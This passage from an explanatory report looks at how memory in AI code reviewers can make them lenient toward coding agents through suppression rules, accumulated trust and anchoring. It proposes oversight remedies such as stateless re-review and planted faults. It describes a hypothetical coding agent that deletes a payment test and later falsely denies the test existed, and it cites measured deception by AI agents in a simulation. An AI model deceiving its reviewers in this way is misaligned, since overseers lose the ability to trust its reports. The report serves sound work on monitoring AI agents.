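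However, removing comments can also remove valid warnings. Atlassian, which makes a reviewer called Rovo Dev, found that simple filters on its comments improved precision but lowered recall. Stored rules can have the same effect. The Bugbot user's dismissal justified omitting comments about those ten places as long as the failure remained impossible, but a rule never to mention the pattern again would also suppress the warning about a payment that can fail.

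A team may dismiss a warning because it was wrong, because it was right but the team has other priorities, or because the case is an exception to a rule the team still holds. A downvote doesn't show which reason applies. Copilot's users can now mark a comment as "Incorrect" or "Won't fix" when they close it. GitHub uses these answers to improve the product and doesn't mention adding them to Copilot's memory. A reviewer that learned from them could treat "Incorrect" as a reason to stop giving the warning and "Won't fix" as a decision about one change.

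The wording of the rule matters too. CodeAnt AI's *Learnings*, the documentation for another reviewer, shows a developer telling the reviewer never to raise type errors or value errors anywhere in the repository. A separate program may catch type errors, such as text where the code needs a number, but it is much less likely to catch value errors, such as an order for minus three books.

CodeRabbit's *What do I do if Learnings appear to not be working?* gives the example of a stored rule telling the AI reviewer to assume that submitted code always compiles. The reviewer sometimes reported compilation problems despite the rule. The rule is sensible if an automatic check compiles every change, but it would remain in memory if someone later removed the check.

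A rule that suppresses warnings is harder to correct than one that adds comments. According to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation, teams can see how many findings involved each rule and what share of those findings they accepted. A rule that only suppresses warnings would produce few findings or none, and nobody can downvote a warning that was never posted. The team would learn of a missed fault mainly if a human reviewer noticed it and commented on it. That may seldom happen with code written by AI agents, since more than half of the reviewed pull requests in the GitHub study at the start of this report had only AI reviewers.

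CodeRabbit shows how often its reviewer has applied each rule and when it last did so. This helps a team find rules that are no longer used, but a harmful rule that applies to many changes would look valuable. CodeRabbit also advises teams to review their rules every quarter and to close one-off exceptions without creating a rule.

Written rules offer some protection, because CodeRabbit gives written instructions for particular files priority over learned rules. Cursor includes a sample rule that reports any server code submitted without tests as a blocking bug. Bugbot puts written rules in the same block of text as learned ones, and a developer can ask it to list every rule it used in a review. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, another forum user asks for human approval before a learned rule becomes active and for a link from each rule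 to the comments that produced it.

### What research systems store

Academic work on AI judges has mostly used memory differently. You et al. sort it into three kinds. *Process memory* holds the findings of an evaluation still under way, such as a fact-checker's searches and the evidence found so far. *Artifact memory* holds reports, document pages or parts of images that the judge can reopen later in the case. *Experience memory* holds lessons from past evaluations for use in new ones. CodeRabbit's learned rules and many of Copilot's stored facts fit best into this last kind.

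The few research systems with experience memory mainly collect mistakes. One tests models' factual accuracy, keeps the cases they handled badly, and uses those cases to plan further tests. Another critiques answers to questions about tables and adds a template to its collection after correcting a new type of error. These memories add to what a judge looks for instead of reducing it, as a suppression rule does.

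The survey's warning about memory concerns an early system, also called Agent-as-a-Judge. When its developers tested what each component contributed, the results suggested that memory had limited benefit and might spread errors. For example, a judge that wrongly concludes at one step that a requirement has been met may rely on that conclusion at the next. This evidence comes from a single system and concerns memory within a case.

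### Acceptance is not accuracy

Commercial reviewers are often judged by their resolution rate, the share of comments that lead the developer to change the code. Zhao reports that Bugbot's rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78%. Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, but some may have been correct comments that developers had no time for or didn't understand. Another language model also classified each comment in the more recent sample as addressed or not. Zhao attributes Bugbot's improvement over this period entirely to Cursor's own offline experiments, so the rise is not evidence that learned rules work.

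Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports the best commercial experiment on this question. For some pull requests, the software found a similar earlier change in the same repository and showed the AI reviewer the old code and the discussion about it. In a week of live use in March 2026, the resolution rate was 41.90% in 875 reviews with this history and 31.92% in 7,777 reviews without it.

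With history, the reviewer also made slightly fewer comments, 2.11 per review instead of 2.28. Commenting less can raise the resolution rate, but it doesn't explain this increase, because developers acted on more comments per review, about 0.88 with history and 0.73 without (the resolution rate multiplied by comments per review). The history may not be the cause, because Atlassian doesn't say whether the comparison group was limited to changes for which a similar earlier one existed, and such changes may be easier to comment on usefully.

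With the history, the reviewer also made 8% fewer tool calls per review (37.2 instead of 40.4). Atlassian interprets this as the reviewer becoming more decisive. The trust model predicts this kind of reduction, which may be harmless if the old discussion answered questions that the reviewer would otherwise have had to investigate. The resolution rate can't show whether it was harmless, because it doesn't measure faults that the reviewer never mentioned.

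Atlassian's offline tests looked for missed faults by comparing the AI reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers. On 220 changes, recall rose from 7.3% to 9.8% and precision from 5.9% to 8.3% with the full history, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Of the twelve comparisons using history from the same repository, one was statistically significant, which is not much more than chance alone would produce.

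Developers' acceptance of comments could also become a less independent measure of a reviewer's usefulness. According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot now closes its own comments once it judges that a later commit has addressed them. If companies count those comments as successes, a reviewer that closes comments too readily will appear more useful.

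### Is anyone measuring strictness?

A reviewer's average performance can hide a decline. Suppose a reviewer without memory catches 60% of serious faults every month. With memory, it catches 72% in the first month, then 70%, 66%, 62%, 58% and 56%. Its six-month average with memory is 64%, four points higher than without, even though it did worse in the last two months. An average over many agents could likewise hide that the reviewer has become lenient towards one of them.

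None of the measures these companies have published tracks how strict one reviewer is towards one agent over time. The closest is a GitHub feature, announced in *Copilot code review* (November 2026), that shows how developers respond to Copilot's comments in each repository. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) introduced data with separate fields for who wrote a change and who reviewed it. But the data cover only how long each stage of review takes, and so far both fields can only be "human".

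A company could build a measure of accumulated trust from the tools it has. Copilot can now choose among three levels of review based on how complex and risky a change seems, and each review shows the level chosen. GitHub doesn't list the author's record among the factors. If one coding agent's changes began to get the lightest level more often while their size and subject stayed the same, that would be a sign of accumulated trust.

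Cursor lets business customers download the date, pull request number and findings of every Bugbot review. A company could match these with each pull request's author and plot the number of findings per change for each agent over time. A decline would be ambiguous, though, because the agent might have improved.

Planted faults would remove that ambiguity. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark of GitHub pull requests with reference answers from several sources, could supply realistic material. Bugbot has a test mode that runs a full review without posting comments. A company could use it every month to submit changes with known faults under a coding agent's name, once with the learned rules on and once with them off. If both versions missed more faults over time, the likely cause would be an update to the underlying model. If only the version with the rules missed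 more, the cause would be what the reviewer had learned.

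## What a reviewer should remember and forget

Taking away a reviewer's memory is the simplest remedy if memory makes it too lenient, but a stateless reviewer can't notice a problem that only shows up across several episodes. Suppose a coding agent removes a payment test in change 20 and writes that it will restore the test in the next release. In change 50, it writes that the payment service never had such a test. Each description looks reasonable on its own, so only a reviewer that has both can see the contradiction.

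Xu and colleagues estimated how much an auditor misses this way by comparing two auditors in their start-up simulation, one that had the whole transcript and one that saw only the single step after each stressful event. The deception rate found with the whole transcript was higher by an average of 7.1 percentage points across four of the performers, a relative increase of about 16%. The gap ranged from 2.4 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 12.6 for GPT-4o. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns after the event that seems to have prompted them.

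The smaller gaps could be due to chance. The two auditors may also have judged different sets of steps, since about half the tasks had no event. People who checked the whole-transcript auditor mostly agreed with it, so most of the extra cases were probably real. However, Xu and colleagues don't report checking those cases separately.

This auditor read the transcript after the project ended. It had taken no part in the project, so it had no earlier verdicts of its own to defend, and it was told to judge independently of the supervisor's comments. A company could copy this arrangement by having a stateless reviewer check each change and a separate auditor read the whole record once a month. The auditor would find some problems only after the changes had gone live. It would also have far more to read than in the simulation, where a transcript had about 16 rounds.

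### Remedies that researchers have tested

Temkit (2026) recommends in *AMEL* that each item be judged in a fresh conversation. This rules out any influence from earlier verdicts, but it would also change a fair number of decisions. In the yes-or-no experiment described earlier, the judge's most common answer differed with and without a history in 15.3% of comparisons. The share was 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals.

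Some of those changes seem to have been improvements, with the history moving judges towards the answer Temkit had labelled correct. A fresh conversation therefore makes verdicts independent but not necessarily more accurate. It also costs more, because the provider can't reuse its processing of one long conversation. Temkit suggests that companies on a budget save fresh conversations for doubtful items, which they can identify from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no".

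Temkit recommends that companies that have to judge many items in one conversation mix good and bad ones. Rejections rose over the conversation when the bad items came last, but not when three small models judged 21 items in a mixed order. The rise may have happened only because the bad items came last, so its disappearance is weak evidence that mixing helps. On average, the verdicts also differed more from those given in fresh conversations when the order was mixed (11.6 percentage points) than when it was sorted (1.5 points).

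A simpler idea is to warn the judge to ignore its history. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this warning on one summarization task, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It also tested an instruction to reason step by step through each criterion before scoring. With the standard prompt, an earlier failing score lowered the average grade by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, so neither instruction reduced the total effect. With the warning, an earlier 3.9 no longer led to a higher grade than an earlier 1.0, but any earlier score still lowered the grade.

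The warning raised grades whether or not a text was shown with an earlier score. With an earlier score, the average grade rose from 3.82 under the standard prompt to 4.04, just over the pass mark. Without one, it rose from 4.25 to 4.50. A test using only texts with earlier scores would have made the warning look effective, so a company that tests a remedy should try it both with and without the history.

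The warning worked better on the messaging campaigns. When the experimenters attached wrong labels to samples, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% under the standard prompt. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the label. Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the older classifier's errors when it saw the old label (22.5%) than when it didn't (29.7%). In the summarization test, the warning used about 6% more tokens than the standard prompt, and step-by-step reasoning used about 18% more. The warning adds few enough tokens to be worth trying, but these results don't show that it would work for another model or task.

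Bensal and colleagues tried to repair the memory itself. They used Mem0, the commercial system whose notes had most often led models to adopt a user's mistaken view, and tested three changes with GPT-5.2. The first added a caveat that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. The second had Mem0 extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary that recorded who said what.

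| What the model received | Adopted the user's moral view | Adopted the user's science or medicine mistake | Correct on a separate recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Mem0 notes with a caveat | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Mem0 notes that include the assistant's side | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Only the caveat lowered the score on the recall test, which has 1,986 questions about ten very long conversations, perhaps because it made the model rely less on useful memories too. With the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's moral view 6.1% of the time, and the summaries came closest to that rate. Their advantage doesn't seem to come from keeping more text, because they were about as condensed as ordinary notes, and in a separate test shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones.

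Neither of the two better methods is ready for use. The researchers labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them. As a result, the notes often recorded a mistake and its correction as one person's conflicting views. In a reviewer's memory, the coding agent might appear to have both claimed and denied that another test covers its change. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up. The tests also used simulated chats between a user and an assistant, not reviews. Still, they suggest that a reviewer's record of a dispute should include the agent's claim, the reviewer's objection and how the dispute ended.

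### Designs that follow from the causes

The three suspected effects have different causes, so a design that reduces one may not reduce another. Most of these designs have had little or no direct testing on AI reviewers.

| Design | Effects it should reduce | Main cost | Tested on AI reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store facts but not verdicts | Anchoring, and to some extent the other two | Useful precedents are lost | Partly: GitHub tested a memory of facts, but not against a memory of verdicts |
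| Hide the agent's identity | Accumulated trust | The agent's record no longer informs the review | Only in related settings |
| Give a first verdict before reading the history | Anchoring and accumulated trust | A second reading of each case | Not directly |
| Put expiry dates on notes | Normalized deviance and accumulated trust | Rare but important warnings disappear | In commercial use, but not tested for these effects |
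| Rotate reviewers with separate memories | Accumulated trust, and to some extent the other two | Each reviewer knows less | Not directly |
| Re-review a random sample without memory | None directly, but it can reveal all three | Extra reviews | Not for this purpose |

A reviewer should remember facts but not verdicts, though the two are often hard to tell apart. For example, a note that small changes don't need tests reads like a fact about the code but is a summary of past approvals. If the team did decide to allow an exception, it could add it to the written rules, with its conditions and the name of the person who approved it.

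The reviewer should also record what it checked. In the trust model, a reviewer became too confident because it counted unchecked approvals as clean episodes. Recording "tests not run" would prevent that mistake.

Liu and colleagues found that a record's contents affected cooperation more than its length did. A short file of past approvals could likewise influence a reviewer more than a long file of facts about the code, so shortening the notes would not replace choosing their contents carefully.

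**Hiding the agent's identity.** Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested a version of this on agents that answer questions together. Five copies of a model each gave an answer, saw the answer of one other copy, and answered again. When two copies had disagreed, the researchers compared how often a copy switched to the other's answer with how often it kept its own. Their model divides the gap between these two rates into two parts:

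gap = [(belief in the other's answer − belief in its own) + (weight on the other − weight on itself)] / total belief

Here "belief" is how strongly the copy favoured each answer before the exchange, and the weights are the extra influence an answer gets from being labelled as the other copy's or its own. Without the labels, the copy has no basis for weighting the answers unequally, so the second part should disappear. On a benchmark of exam questions, removing the labels reduced the gap for Qwen-32B from 0.608 to 0.024. When the labels were present, the model had apparently been deferring to the other copy largely because of them.

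A smaller gap doesn't mean more correct answers. The labels also showed only whose answer it was, whereas a reviewer may know an agent by its record. Hiding the agent's name would discard real evidence about it, and the reviewer might still recognize the agent from its coding style. A company could keep some of the benefit of that evidence by having separate software use the agent's record to decide which changes get a deep check, without showing the record to the reviewer that judges them. Hiding identity wouldn't fix a standard that has slipped for every agent.

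A reviewer could judge the change alone, save its verdict, and only then read its notes and decide whether to revise. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how a model might handle the second step. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice supposedly from another model, along with how accurate that model was, and let it answer again. Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not.

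A reviewer that sees its first verdict might therefore be less swayed by its notes. But it might also ignore a good reason to revise, such as a note that another test covers the function. The researchers also found the opposite problem, in which models gave advice that contradicted them more weight than its stated accuracy justified. It is hard to predict which tendency would be stronger in a code review.

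The company can set a fixed rule for this decision instead of leaving it to the model. You et al. describe judging systems in which several judges work separately and a fixed rule combines their results. A similar rule could let the reviewer withdraw an objection only if its notes contain a specific fact that answers it, and could send other disagreements to a person. The second reading would take less work than a full review if the reviewer only had to compare its first report with the notes. The company could also compare the results with and without memory for every change.

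An expiry date limits how long an old exception can influence new verdicts. In the moving-standard example, the norm moved 0.2 units per episode, or 10 units in fifty episodes. If the company deleted all stored exceptions every ten episodes, and the reviewer then went back to the written rule, the norm would never move more than 2 units. Deleting each exception at a certain age would work less well. If violations have been getting worse, the oldest exceptions are the mildest, so the reviewer would be left with the worst ones as precedents. A timer that restarts whenever a note is useful, like Copilot's, could also keep a frequently used exception in memory indefinitely.

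Besides being out of date, a note can be wrong, planted by someone, or applied too widely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, lists all of these problems and finds that memory management is still poorly specified. If the software applies an exception for one file to the whole project, the note can do harm on its first day. Deleting it may not be enough, because the reviewer may already have written other notes based on it. If each note listed the notes it came from, a company could find and remove the ones based on the deleted note too. The survey proposes testing how well a memory recovers from bad entries, as well as how good its answers are.

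Evidence from human inspections gives some support for rotating reviewers. Medical device plants had fewer recalls when an investigator returned after a colleague's visit. Changing an AI reviewer's model while keeping its notes would hardly count as rotation, so each reviewer needs its own memory. If four reviewers split the coding agent's 49 clean changes, each would see about 12. By the trust formula, each would put the chance of a violation in the next change at about 1/14, compared with 1/51 for a single reviewer that had seen all 49. In the earlier example, deep checks stopped after 48 clean episodes. With four reviewers, they would continue until the agent had submitted about 192 changes, which gives more protection but requires four times as many deep checks on an honest agent.

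A second reviewer may also be less inclined to defend the first one's verdict. In the latitude experiment, seeing the first answer made Gemma more likely to keep it, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. But in the messaging data, GPT-4.1 followed wrong labels from another source, so the new reviewer shouldn't see the old verdict. Splitting the history also makes patterns harder to notice, so a separate auditor with the whole record would be useful.

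### Re-reviewing one change in twenty

A company can check whether memory has made its reviewer less strict even if it doesn't know which effect is responsible. Suppose the reviewer handles 1,000 changes a month. The company picks 50 of them (5%) at random and gives each to a stateless copy of the reviewer, which has the same model, rules and tools but gets no notes and doesn't see the first verdict.

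A reviewer with memory and a copy without it will sometimes disagree even if memory has no effect, because a model can judge the same case differently each time. In Temkit's experiment, a judge with no history gave its most common answer to an item 96.9% of the time. At that rate, two copies would disagree in about 6% of cases (2 × 0.969 × 0.031), or three in 50. These disagreements should be about equally likely to go either way.

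Now suppose that memory makes the reviewer approve 5 percentage points more changes, about the size of the shift after a mostly "yes" history in Temkit's experiment. If this adds lenient verdicts and leaves the ordinary disagreements as they were, the company should expect the following numbers in a month:

| Disagreements in 50 re-reviews | No effect | 5-point shift | 20-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
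| Reviewer approves, stateless copy blocks | 1.5 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Reviewer blocks, stateless copy approves | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

To measure lost strictness, the company should compare the two rows rather than count total disagreements, because memory can change verdicts in both directions. If memory has no effect, each disagreement is equally likely to be lenient or strict, and the chance that 20 or more out of 30 are lenient is less than 5%.

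With a 5-point shift, collecting 30 disagreements would take about 270 re-reviews, or about five and a half months at 50 re-reviews a month. About 22 of the 30 should be lenient, and the test would detect the shift roughly four times in five. A single month with four lenient disagreements and one or two strict ones would be only weak evidence of a shift.

A 20-point shift would usually show up within the first month, when there would be about 13 disagreements. If at least ten of them were lenient, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

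The wait could be longer than five and a half months. If memory changed 15.3% of verdicts, as histories did in Temkit's experiment, but the net shift was still 5 points, the company would need about 380 re-reviews, which would take seven and a half months. If the reviewer started at its normal standard and became one point more lenient each month, the test would usually detect the change after about eight months, when the shift had reached eight points. Re-reviewing 20% of changes would cut the five and a half months to about six weeks, at four times the cost. The company should decide in advance when to run the test, because checking every month against the same 5% limit would produce more false alarms.

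The sample has to include changes that the reviewer blocked. If the company re-reviewed only approved changes, every disagreement would look like leniency, even if memory had no effect.

Someone also has to read the disagreements, though 30 cases in five and a half months is not a heavy workload. The reviewer may have been right to approve a change because its notes contained a fact that the copy didn't have. If the notes contained only earlier approvals or the agent's good record, and the written rule clearly required a test, the reviewer has probably become too lenient. The re-reviews can't reveal faults that both versions miss, and such faults may be common because both versions run on the same model. The company would need to plant known faults to find those.
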